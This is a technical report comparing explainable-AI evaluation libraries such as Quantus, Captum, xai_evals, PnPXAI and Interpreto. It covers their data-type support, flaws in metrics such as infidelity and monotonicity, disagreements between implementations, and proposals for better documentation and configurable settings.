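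The count of three correctness metrics for text probably understates what was available. ERASER had offered comprehensiveness and sufficiency since 2019, but it isn't among the 17 libraries. Le and colleagues searched GitHub for "XAI evaluation" and "explainable AI evaluation", which could easily miss a project that uses the word "rationales" instead. The gap between text and the other data types was real, but it was partly due to language and image researchers using different names for similar work.

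None of the 17 libraries covered five of the 12 criteria:

- how complicated the feature interactions in an explanation are
- the explanation's format and structure
- whether it states how certain it is
- whether it is relevant to its users' needs
- how far users can interact with it or control it.

Le and colleagues think user studies may suit the last three better than automatic metrics, so more software wouldn't necessarily fill all these gaps.

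Le and colleagues also had to distinguish the data a library accepts from the data its metrics can evaluate. Documentation rarely stated which data each metric suited, so they read the source code and the papers that introduced the metrics. They recorded whether a library's developers claimed support for a data type or whether the claim appeared only in the original paper. For example, Effective Complexity counts the scores above a threshold, which would work for words as well as pixels, but Quantus's developers did not claim to support text. Quantus was the only library that accepted time series, yet none of the 86 metrics explicitly supported them.

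Le and colleagues urged developers to list the data types each metric supports. Quantus now does this, and its developers worked on these labels for version 0.4.2, according to the release notes collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus*.

### What the main libraries offer now

The table below covers 11 libraries, and its last column gives the version or year each row describes. The rows for AIX 360, OpenXAI and InterpretDL are based mostly on the survey by Le and colleagues, so those libraries may have changed since. "Metrics for text" means metrics designed for words or adapted to them.

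| Library | Data accepted | Metric families | Metrics for text | Model frameworks | Version or year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantus | Images, tables, time series, some text | All six | None | PyTorch, TensorFlow | 0.6.0 (July 2025) |
| Captum | Images, text, tables, time series | Faithfulness, stability | None | PyTorch | 2025 |
| AIX 360 | Images, text, tables | Faithfulness | None | scikit-learn, PyTorch, TensorFlow, Keras | 0.2.1 (2022) |
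| OpenXAI | Tables | Faithfulness, stability, known-answer tests | None | PyTorch | 2022 |
| InterpretDL | Images, text | Faithfulness, localisation | None | PaddlePaddle | 2.4.1 (2022) |
| Xplique | Images, tables, time series | Faithfulness, stability, complexity, randomisation | None | TensorFlow, PyTorch through a wrapper | Undated documentation |
| BEExAI | Tables | Faithfulness, stability, complexity | None | Takes attributions from other libraries | 2024 |
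| xai_evals | Images, tables | Faithfulness, stability | None | scikit-learn, XGBoost, PyTorch, TensorFlow | February 2025 |
| PnPXAI | Images, text, tables, time series, images with text | Faithfulness, stability, complexity | None | PyTorch, XGBoost | 2025 |
| EvalxNLP | Text | Faithfulness, complexity, plausibility | Soft word removal, agreement with marked words | Hugging Face | 2025 |
| Interpreto | Text | Faithfulness | Deletion and insertion of tokens, words or sentences | Hugging Face | 2025 |

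Hugging Face is a company that hosts thousands of open models and publishes the software that many researchers use to run language models.

Seven of the 11 libraries accept at least some text, but only two have metrics made for text. Published comparisons also disagree on what counts as having metrics. For example, *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) lists Captum as having none, although it has an infidelity metric and a sensitivity metric.

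**Xplique**'s attribution methods accept images, time series and tables, according to its *Explanations toolbox for Tensorflow 2*. Its metrics may not all suit tables, however. They initially covered images and now also support time series, according to release notes reposted on Safety CLI's website. Researchers have mainly worked on evaluating attributions for computer vision, according to Xplique's documentation.

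**OpenXAI** is narrower but fits its data better. It tests real attributions by altering the important or unimportant columns, and it also includes an artificial data set of 5,000 rows and 20 continuous columns for which the correct explanations are known. This data set can't be used to test how a method handles categorical columns such as employment status.

**PnPXAI** covers the most data types. It inspects a model, selects the attribution methods that should work with it, and adjusts their settings for the best score on a chosen metric. Kim and colleagues excluded criteria that need human judgement and kept three, which correspond to faithfulness, stability and complexity. By default, PnPXAI optimises ABPC, which compares two deletion curves.

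The automatic adjustment makes a suitable baseline even more important. If the replacement for a missing word is poor, the software will select settings that score well with that replacement, and the resulting attribution may reflect the metric's flaw more than the model's behavior. Kim and colleagues partly guarded against this with a check on liver scans, but they ran no equivalent check on text. After adjusting the settings for ABPC, they compared the attributions with liver regions that doctors had marked, and most methods matched those regions more closely than before.

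PnPXAI's labels also leave out combinations that the software can handle. PnPXAI selects methods from a table that lists only LIME and Kernel SHAP for tabular data. Yet Kim and colleagues also applied Integrated Gradients to a table of 79 medical measurements, which was possible because their model was a neural network. As with Quantus, a missing label may mean only that the developers haven't planned for that combination.

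### A table library with doubtful metrics for tables

**xai_evals** has separate sets of metrics for tables and images, as supporters of specialised metrics want. But some of the table formulas, as defined in *xai_evals* (Seth, Rathore and colleagues, 2025), don't measure what their names suggest.

Their faithfulness score changes one feature at a time, multiplies the size of the change in the output by the size of that feature's score, and averages the results:

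faithfulness = (1/n) × Σ |f(x) − f(x′ᵢ)| × |aᵢ|

Here x′ᵢ is the row after a change to feature i, and aᵢ is the feature's attribution score. Higher faithfulness is supposed to be better. In the loan example, removing income, debt, years in job and age lowers the output by 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, which equal their attribution scores. The faithfulness is (0.16 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.055.

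An attribution that wrongly gave the whole 0.80 to income would get (0.40 × 0.80) / 4 = 0.08, a higher faithfulness than the correct attribution gets. For any fixed total, putting everything on the most important column gives the highest faithfulness. Doubling every attribution score would also double the faithfulness, although the doubled scores would no longer match the effects. A correlation, which Quantus uses for Faithfulness Estimate, avoids both problems.

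The monotonicity formula calculates the share of pairs of neighbouring columns whose attribution scores have the same sign. It doesn't use the model's output, so any attribution with only positive scores gets a perfect 1. It also depends on column order. If four scores have the signs +, −, +, −, the result is 0, but listing the two positive columns first raises it to 2/3. A table's column order carries no information, so this formula is less suitable for tables than many metrics designed for images.

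Seth and colleagues say a high sufficiency score is good, but their formula subtracts the output for the selected features from the original output. A good selection keeps the output high, so it gets a low score. An evaluator who followed the description would rank the methods in reverse.

### Does Quantus support text yet?

Quantus still lacks full text support. When Le and colleagues surveyed the libraries in 2022, its developers had already announced text as their next addition. In May 2026, the project page by Hedström and colleagues still listed images, time series and tables, followed by "NLP next up!" (NLP is natural language processing, the field that works on text.)

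Hedström and colleagues released version 0.6.0 in July 2025, and it was still the latest version in June 2026. According to the release notes, it added initial support for Hugging Face models, limited to sequence classification, in which a model gives a whole text one label, such as "positive". The library can now get predictions from such a model without extra code, but the notes list no metrics for text and no function for replacing words. They also don't mention models that generate text or label each word separately.

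Other documents are inconsistent about whether Quantus supports text. *Tutorial INVICTA Spring School 2024*, a course by the developers, states that it works with text as well as tables and time series. In an earlier demonstration for text, Sereda warns that it is "not a working example yet" and relies on an unreleased version of the library.

In the public GitHub discussion *NLP data and model support*, a developer recommends metrics that don't alter the input, such as those for complexity and randomisation. Entropy and the Random Logit Test can therefore run on text such as a review once another library has produced the attributions. Faithfulness and stability metrics require a suitable way to alter the text.

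Quantus lets users substitute their own function for altering inputs, so they can write much of the missing text support themselves. The new function must accept the same arguments and return the same kind of result as the original. For a film review, it could replace the selected positions with the model's mask token. It would also have to leave the markers for the start and end of the text unchanged, and replace all the tokens of a long word at once. Two evaluators may write this function differently.

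### Treating a table row as a picture

*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* takes the opposite approach, changing the data to suit the software. Pereira and colleagues wanted to run Selectivity, a deletion test, on table rows. Quantus labels the metric as image-only because it removes square patches from an array with four dimensions: batch size, colour channels, height and width.

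Pereira and colleagues therefore reshaped each row into a four-dimensional array and treated every feature as a pixel. The loan application could become a picture one pixel high and four wide, with a single colour channel. They replaced the features one at a time, as in any deletion test. The only extra step is to turn the picture back into a row before each run of the model, so the outputs would be the same as without the reshaping. The reshaping is harmless here because the metric doesn't use the fact that income is next to debt. It may also have been unnecessary, because Quantus already supports Pixel-Flipping for tables, and that metric also removes single features in order of importance.

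The reshaping is harmless only when the patch is a single pixel. Selectivity uses 8 × 8 patches by default. If an evaluator reshaped a 64-column row into an 8 × 8 image and kept this default, the metric would remove the whole row in one step. Every attribution would then get the same score, because there would be no order to test.

Smaller patches cause a less obvious error. Suppose the software removes the loan columns in neighbouring pairs, starting with the pair that has the higher total score. The two rows of the table below use the same model and attribution and differ only in layout.

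| First pair | Second pair | Outputs | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and debt | Years in job and age | 0.90, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Income and years in job | Debt and age | 0.90, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.45 |

The difference of 0.05 comes entirely from the order of the columns in the file. Other metrics in Quantus depend on neighbours to different degrees.

| Metric | How it uses the array | Suitable for a reshaped row? |
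|---|---|---|
| Complexity, Sparseness | Looks only at the list of scores | Yes |
| Max Sensitivity | Measures the overall size of a change | Yes, if the small changes suit the columns |
| Region Perturbation | Removes a square area | Only with one-pixel areas |
| IROF | Removes segments of similar neighbouring pixels | No |
| ROAD | Fills each gap from the surrounding pixels | No |

IROF would still run on a large enough table. But if the income and postcode columns were adjacent and had similar values after rescaling, the segmentation algorithm could group them as one object, and the resulting score would look as precise as any other.

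Even with one-pixel patches, the choice of baseline can cause errors. Quantus offers baseline options for Selectivity such as "black", "white" and "mean", which make sense for colours. If Quantus averages over the whole input, the mean for a loan application would combine income, age and years in job. The evaluator needs a separate mean for each column, which requires a custom replacement function.

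The second error is splitting up categorical columns. Pereira and colleagues used one-hot encoding, which turns each categorical column into several numbers, and such columns made up 37% of the features in an average data set. If each number is treated as a pixel, deletion replaces a column's numbers separately instead of together. The same error could occur with an ordinary row, but it is easy to overlook in image software because pixels aren't grouped this way.

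To check whether a metric depends on column order, the evaluator shuffles the columns and their attribution scores in the same way, then restores the original order each time before running the model. The metric's score should stay the same, apart from variation caused by random sampling. If it changes, the metric depends on which columns are adjacent, which has no meaning in a table. Passing the check doesn't show that the replacement values are sensible, so the evaluator still has to inspect a few altered rows.

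### One general library or several specialised ones?

Supporters of general libraries argue that shared software makes results easier to compare and code easier to maintain. If every team uses the same deletion code, a difference between two attribution methods is less likely to come from a programming choice. An improvement to the code also helps everyone who uses it, whether they evaluate tables or photographs. For example, the developers of Quantus rewrote five faithfulness metrics to process many inputs at once, and Hedström and colleagues report that this made existing faithfulness metrics 12 times faster. They checked the new versions against the old ones over 30 random runs per sample.

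The survey by Le and colleagues partly supports the argument about maintenance. They scored each library from 0 to 5 for active maintenance, and six of the 12 evaluation libraries scored 2 or less. Many were probably research projects that their developers stopped updating after publishing the paper. Quantus scored 5, but so did Ablation, a much smaller library with a single metric for tables. A narrow library can be well maintained if someone has a reason to keep working on it.

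Judging by the comparison table, general libraries don't seem to serve all data types equally. Quantus has metrics from all six families but none made for text. Captum accepts four data types but has only two metrics. PnPXAI comes closest to combining a wide range of data with a reasonable choice of metrics, but it offers only three families and doesn't measure agreement with words that people have marked. The long wait for text support in Quantus also shows a drawback of relying on one project, since users whose data type isn't the developers' priority have to wait or write their own code.

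Specialised libraries can handle details that a general one leaves to the user. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) works with Hugging Face models that classify or generate text, and offers choices that have no equivalent in a pixel-based library. Users can score tokens, words or whole sentences, with words as the default because fragments of words are hard to interpret. For generated text, they can select one word of the answer and see which parts of the prompt contributed to it.

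Interpreto's two metrics are deletion and insertion, which *RISE* introduced for photographs. The calculation is the same as for images, but the library divides and alters the input in ways specific to text.

The case for specialised metrics is stronger with EvalxNLP. It measures how well explanations agree with the words people have marked as evidence, and the boxes and outlines used in image libraries are poorly suited to this. Its soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency also rely on word embeddings. To use these metrics in Quantus, an evaluator would have to write both the metrics and the code to prepare the text.

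The text-specific libraries EvalxNLP and Interpreto don't measure stability. General libraries such as Captum and PnPXAI do, but they don't offer the test that replaces words with synonyms. Sereda's unfinished Quantus demonstration, which installed a package for generating altered sentences, would have covered stability metrics for text.

Specialised libraries may also lack full support for a particular model. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues wrote their own code for gradient and perturbation methods because standard libraries only partly supported the design of DeBERTa-v3, a language model that represents each token with separate lists of numbers for its content and its position. They compared five attribution methods in pairs, listing each method's 20 highest-scoring tokens and dividing the number of tokens in both lists by the number in either. Two lists with 10 tokens in common would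 score 10/30 = 0.33.

This overlap is easy to compute for any model, but it measures only agreement between methods, and two methods can both highlight the wrong words. Deletion would test faithfulness more directly, and it needs only the model's outputs. An unusual internal design therefore hinders producing gradient-based attributions more than evaluating them.

The best arrangement would probably be one shared library for the calculations and a separate component for each data type to define the groups, replacements and small changes. Quantus already allows this through custom functions, and Interpreto is similarly divided into parts that alter the text, run the model and combine the results. Developers could maintain the calculations in one place, and specialists in text or tables could check the parts that depend on their data. However, a mistake in the shared code would affect every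 data type, so the developers would need tests for each type.

The choice of library depends on the task. For photographs, Quantus has the widest range of metrics, and Xplique is an alternative for TensorFlow users. For tables, an evaluator can use Quantus's Pixel-Flipping, Faithfulness Correlation and complexity metrics, with a custom function that replaces each column by its own mean and treats a category as one unit. For text, EvalxNLP is better for classification when people have marked the evidence, and Interpreto is better for generated text. For a model that reads images and text together, PnPXAI is a starting point, but the evaluator should check how it replaces each type of input before trusting a joint ranking.

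## Why libraries disagree on the same metric, and the proposed remedies

Two libraries can score the same attribution with a metric of the same name and get results that differ by a factor of thousands. The clearest example is infidelity, a faithfulness metric that four libraries offered by the end of 2022. Its definition leaves an important choice to the evaluator, and developers have chosen differently.

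### One formula, many possible tests

Infidelity measures how well attribution scores predict the change in a model's output when the input changes. Yeh and colleagues define it as:

INFD(Φ, f, x) = E[(I·Φ(f, x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

- x is the input, written as a list of numbers, and f(x) is the model's output.
- I is the perturbation, the amount subtracted from each number in the input. The evaluator chooses a probability distribution and draws I from it.
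- Φ(f, x) is the attribution, with one score for each number.
- I·Φ(f, x) is the predicted fall in the output. Each part of the perturbation is multiplied by its score, and the results are added up.
- f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual fall in the output.
- E is the average over all draws of I.

Lower values are better. The earlier model that multiplies two numbers illustrates how much the perturbation matters. For the input (1, 1), Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives each number a score of ½, and the plain gradient gives each a score of 1.

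| Perturbation | Actual fall | Fall predicted by gradient | Infidelity of gradient | Fall predicted by Integrated Gradients | Infidelity of Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower one number by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Set one number to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Set both numbers to 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The gradient scores perfectly when one number changes, and Integrated Gradients scores perfectly when both numbers go to zero. The model, the input and the attributions are the same in every row.

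Yeh and colleagues intended this flexibility. They prove that the best possible attribution depends on the perturbation. If the perturbation is a tiny change to one feature, the best attribution is the gradient. If it sets one feature to zero, the best attribution multiplied by the feature values gives Occlusion, and if it sets random subsets drawn with certain weights to zero, the same product gives the Shapley values. For photographs, they suggest removing squares, because the pixels around scattered missing ones still provide most of the lost information. An infidelity score therefore means little without a description of the perturbation.

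### The same digit in four implementations

Le and colleagues tested whether different implementations of infidelity agree. They classified one handwritten digit from the MNIST data set with the model from the original infidelity paper. They explained the prediction with Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient and GradientSHAP, which averages gradients at random points between a baseline and the input. They then calculated infidelity with the original code and three libraries, using the default settings. They left out a fourth library, XAI-Bench, because it didn't specify its input format.

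| Implementation | Integrated Gradients | GradientSHAP | Plain gradient | Plain gradient ÷ Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 | 8.3 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 | 5.9 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 | 1.3 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 | 216 |

All four rank the methods in the same order, but the gaps between methods differ greatly. The Captum results make the plain gradient look slightly worse than the other two methods, while the Quantus results make it look useless. Le and colleagues conclude that scores from different libraries are not comparable, but comparisons within one library are still valuable.

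The agreement on order is limited evidence because it comes from one image and three methods. Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP are closely related, and their Quantus scores differ by only 3%, so an image of another digit could easily reverse their order. The multiplication example shows that changing the perturbation can completely reverse a ranking.

No later study appears to have repeated the test with more images, methods or metrics. *BEExAI*, for example, compares libraries by counting the metrics, models and data sets in each, instead of running the same metric in all of them.

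### Three causes of the gaps

Le and colleagues attribute the gaps to different default perturbations, and current documentation and code support this. By default, Quantus covers squares of 4 × 4 pixels with black, while InterpretDL covers squares 32, 64 and 128 pixels wide with grey. InterpretDL also enlarges images to 224 pixels unless the user chooses another size. Without enlargement, even its smallest square would be larger than an MNIST image, which is 28 pixels wide. According to Captum's documentation, *Infidelity* has no default perturbation and the user has to supply one. Le and colleagues don't say which perturbation they used with Captum.

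Rescaling is a second cause of disagreement visible in the code. InterpretDL multiplies all the predicted changes by one factor, chosen to bring them as close as possible to the actual changes. Its developers note that this step is missing from the original paper but present in the original code. Captum offers the same step but leaves it off by default, and the Quantus documentation doesn't mention it.

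With rescaling, infidelity tests only whether the attribution scores are in the right proportions, while the published formula also tests whether they are the right size. Rescaling would reduce all six infidelity scores in the multiplication example to 0, because each attribution gives the two numbers equal scores and only the size of those scores is wrong.

This probably explains much of the gap in the MNIST results, if the tested versions worked like the current ones. The two implementations that rescale gave scores below 14, and the other two gave scores in the thousands or millions. Quantus gave the plain gradient a score of 5,356,752, which means a typical error of about 2,314, the square root of that score. Covering a small part of a digit is unlikely to change a classifier's output by nearly that much, so the Quantus result probably reflects the size of the gradient's scores more than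 their accuracy.

The third cause is a mismatch of units. Suppose a model multiplies its single input by 0.5, and the input is 4. The gradient is 0.5 per unit, while the input's whole contribution is 2. If the evaluator sets the input to zero, the perturbation is 4, and multiplying it by the gradient gives the correct fall in output, 4 × 0.5 = 2. Multiplying it by the whole contribution gives 4 × 2 = 8, which is too large. To get 2 from the whole contribution, the evaluator must write the perturbation as 1, meaning "removed". Captum's documentation tells users to match the perturbation to the kind of score. InterpretDL's image code always uses 1 for a changed pixel and 0 for an unchanged one, which suits whole contributions but not the plain gradient.

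### Infidelity for text and tables

The Quantus documentation restricts infidelity to images because the default perturbation is a square, but the formula works on any list of numbers. InterpretDL has a separate version for text, which Le and colleagues' survey doesn't list, so it belongs with EvalxNLP and Interpreto among the libraries that have a metric adapted to text. The text version replaces runs of one to five tokens, or a random 1% to 5% of the tokens in a long document, with padding tokens, and rescales the predictions as the image version does. They are called "masked" tokens in the code, but many models treat padding and mask tokens very differently.

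BEExAI's version of the metric for tables is described as adding noise to the input, but the code subtracts the original row from itself and leaves only the noise. Every altered row therefore consists of values close to zero, and the metric never changes one column while keeping the others fixed.

For the loan application, this version would compare the sum of the scores, 0.80, with the fall in the output from 0.90 to 0.10, assuming that the baseline is zero and the scores are in the right units. The infidelity would be about 0. It would also be about 0 for an attribution that gave the whole 0.80 to age, so the metric doesn't show whether the right columns have the high scores. Saifullah and colleagues also disturbed the whole input at once when infidelity failed to separate most methods on scanned documents.

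BEExAI's code has another problem with regression. It takes the absolute value of the actual change but keeps the sign of the predicted one. If a house is worth £50,000 less than the baseline house, a perfect attribution predicts a change of −£50,000, but the code compares this with +£50,000, so the attribution would get a bad score.

### Confusing names and incomplete documentation

The same metric can have different names in different libraries. The faithfulness metric that Bhatt and colleagues introduced in 2020 is called Faithfulness Correlation in Quantus and "mu fidelity" in PnPXAI. A reader could mistake results under the two names for independent evidence. Counting a library's metrics can also overstate how many distinct ones it has, since *BEExAI* finds that some metrics in Quantus overlap or are versions of each other.

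Several metrics can also share a name. Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* lists "Monotonicity-Arya" and "Monotonicity-Nguyen", distinguished by researchers' surnames. xai_evals has another monotonicity score, which only compares the signs of neighbouring scores. Sensitivity-N is a correlation according to Captum's documentation, but Saifullah and colleagues calculate it as a squared difference.

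Even specialists can confuse metrics with similar names. In their survey, Le and colleagues treat Average Sensitivity in Quantus and Sensitivity in Captum as the same metric, but Captum's current function takes the maximum, not the average. It also divides the result by the size of the original attribution, which is not part of Yeh and colleagues' definition.

The problem also appears in the research literature. In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) examined 11 metric surveys published between 2021 and 2025 and found the same names used for different definitions and different names used for the same property. They also found that researchers often introduce metrics without stating which property each one measures or when its scores are valid.

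Documentation adds to the confusion when it omits the data types a metric supports, or when it gives the limits of a default setting instead of the limits of the metric itself, as Quantus does for infidelity.

### Better documentation and cross-checks

Le and colleagues ask researchers to report the library's version and the metric's settings as well as its name. They ask developers to state the data types, explanation types and input format that each metric accepts, along with the settings recommended in the original paper. They also encourage developers to check their results against other libraries and the original code.

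*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a comparison of attribution methods on image classifiers, is a useful example of how to report metric settings. It lists its settings for Faithfulness Correlation in Quantus (1,000 images, subsets of 224 features, and 20 random subsets per image instead of the default 100) and limits its conclusion about this metric to those settings. These settings also show why an image default may not suit other data, because a loan application with four columns has no subset of 224 features.

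Cross-checks are not always conclusive, because two implementations of a metric can differ without either being wrong. InterpretDL's implementation of infidelity matches the original code but not the formula in the paper, so a developer has to decide which to treat as the standard.

A linear model is a more decisive check (this suggestion is original to this report). Suppose f(x) = 2x₁ + 3x₂ and the attribution is (2, 3). The predicted change then equals the actual change for every perturbation, so any correct version of infidelity should return 0. Doubling the attribution to (4, 6) shows whether the software rescales. If x₁ falls by 1, the predicted fall is 4 and the actual fall is 2, so the published formula gives an infidelity of 4 and the rescaled version gives 0. This test can find errors such as the one in BEExAI's regression code, but it can't show whether a perturbation is sensible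 for real data.

### The XAI Evaluation Card

Gipiškis and Kurasova propose a standard form, the XAI Evaluation Card, to accompany any paper that introduces a metric. They modelled it on model cards, which document what a machine-learning model does and how well it performs. The card has 12 fields in four sections. The table summarises the example card they completed for the deletion metric.

| Section | Fields | Example for deletion |
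|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, property measured, whether the test involves people | Measures faithfulness without human participants |
| Scope and context | Models and data types, assumptions | Images and text; assumes that the baseline is meaningful |
| Implementation and validation | Code, validation evidence, gaming risk, known failures | Very sensitive to the baseline; can mislead when features are correlated |
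| Relationships and limitations | Related metrics, handling of disagreements, limitations | Similar to comprehensiveness; not for use on its own |

The field for gaming risk is especially useful because it describes how a method could score well without being better. For deletion, a method could do this by selecting features whose removal makes the input look unnatural. The field on disagreements shows which metric should take priority. Gipiškis and Kurasova recommend deletion over insertion when the purpose is to find features the model needs, as in a safety audit.

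According to the completed example, a method could game deletion to get a high area under the curve, and correlated features could make the area too low. Both directions are reversed, because a lower area is better for this metric. The card has no field for whether higher or lower is better, whereas the Quantus documentation records this for each metric.

The card is also limited because it describes a metric in general, not a particular run. The deletion example lists zeros, mean values and blurring as possible baselines but has no separate field for the one an evaluator used. Readers of an infidelity card could learn that the perturbation matters without learning why the original code returned 1.21 and Quantus 24,780. Researchers would still need to report the versions and settings they used, as Le and colleagues recommend.

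Gipiškis and Kurasova acknowledge that the card doesn't settle which properties an explanation should have, or whether "faithfulness" in one paper means the same as "fidelity" in another. The card also depends on people filling it in. They suggest starting with workshops, adding the card to existing reproducibility checklists, and providing a machine-readable format. Language models could draft the factual fields, while researchers handle matters of judgement such as gaming risk.

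### What a library should let users specify

The faults above suggest that users should be able to set five things without rewriting a metric. The list is this report's own synthesis, not a published proposal.

| Setting | Photograph | Film review | Loan application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature groups | Square patches | Whole words | Columns, with each category as one unit |
| Removal operation | Replace random sets of patches | Replace all the tokens of one word | Replace one column at a time |
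| Baseline | A blurred copy | The mask token | The column's mean, or a weighted average over categories |
| Small change | Slight noise in brightness | One synonym | A 1% change in income, with categories fixed |
| Target output | Raw score for "dog" | Probability of "positive" | Probability of repayment |

**Feature groups** need to be explicit because a group of fixed size covers different shares of inputs of different sizes. A 4 × 4 square covers 2% of an MNIST image but 0.03% of a 224 × 224-pixel photograph.

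**The removal operation** determines which groups change together. BEExAI's infidelity metric replaces the whole row at once, so it can't test individual columns. Users would know this if they could see which operation the metric uses.

**The baseline** should be separate from the removal operation, so that an evaluator can replace black with grey and leave everything else the same.

Stability metrics make a **small change** to the input and measure how much the explanation changes. Captum's default adds or subtracts up to 0.02 from each input value. This is barely visible when pixels range from 0 to 1, but it changes an income in pounds by at most two pence.

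**The target output** is defined by its scale as well as by the class or word. A probability can't change by more than 1, but the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities can change by much more, so the choice of scale affects any metric that squares the difference.

The software should save these settings with every result, together with its version, any rescaling, and whether higher or lower scores are better. When a setting has no sensible default for the data, the software should stop and require the user to choose a value.

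Some libraries already do part of this. The infidelity function in attribench has no default perturbation or output function, so the user has to choose both. The *metrics* module in xai-units can build perturbations for Captum that account for categorical features and their replacement values. A user could use it with Captum to keep an applicant's employment status as one unit.

### Would more settings make results harder to compare?

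Critics could object that leaving five settings open would worsen the disagreement. Even with only three options for each, a single metric would have 3⁵ = 243 versions, and two research teams might never use the same one. Researchers could also try many versions and report the one that favours their method. Picard and colleagues showed that the choice of baseline alone makes this possible for the deletion metric.

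However, hiding the settings from users does not remove them. Le and colleagues used default settings throughout and still got results that were not comparable, and hiding the settings makes it harder to find out why.

The objection is stronger on selective reporting, because researchers can disclose a setting and still have chosen it to favour their own method. One remedy is to test the whole range of a setting instead of choosing one value. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) found that the threshold for counting parts of a heatmap as highlighted could reverse the ranking of methods, and that low thresholds favoured gradient-based methods. It therefore scores the overlap with the marked region across all thresholds. This works because thresholds lie on a single scale, but the options for removing a word, such as replacing it with a mask token or a blank space or deleting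 it, have no natural scale to test across.

Averaging over different perturbations can also mix separate questions. In the multiplication example, an average would hide that the gradient perfectly predicts the effect of changing one input, while Integrated Gradients perfectly predicts the effect of changing the inputs together. Shanklin and colleagues argue that evaluators should instead justify each choice by the explanation's purpose.

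Their main example is the notice US lenders must send to explain the principal reasons for refusing credit. The official guidance suggests comparing the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the baseline should be an approved applicant close to that line, since the notice should show where the application fell short. A procedure from researchers at Wells Fargo allows such a baseline, although its published example uses a much stronger applicant.

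The purpose doesn't determine every setting. Suppose the procedure measures risk as the log-odds of default. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit checks add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with room for two reasons would name missed payments and credit checks. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the reasons in the notice. Replacing one factor at a time would reveal this, but that method fails when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, because correcting only one changes nothing and both factors score zero.

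The best compromise is probably a small number of named presets for each data type, with every setting adjustable. Researchers would run at least one preset so their results can be compared with other work, then justify any settings they chose for their own purpose. Presets would be easiest to agree on for photographs, where researchers have already compared many baselines. For generated text, researchers still disagree on what should replace a missing word.
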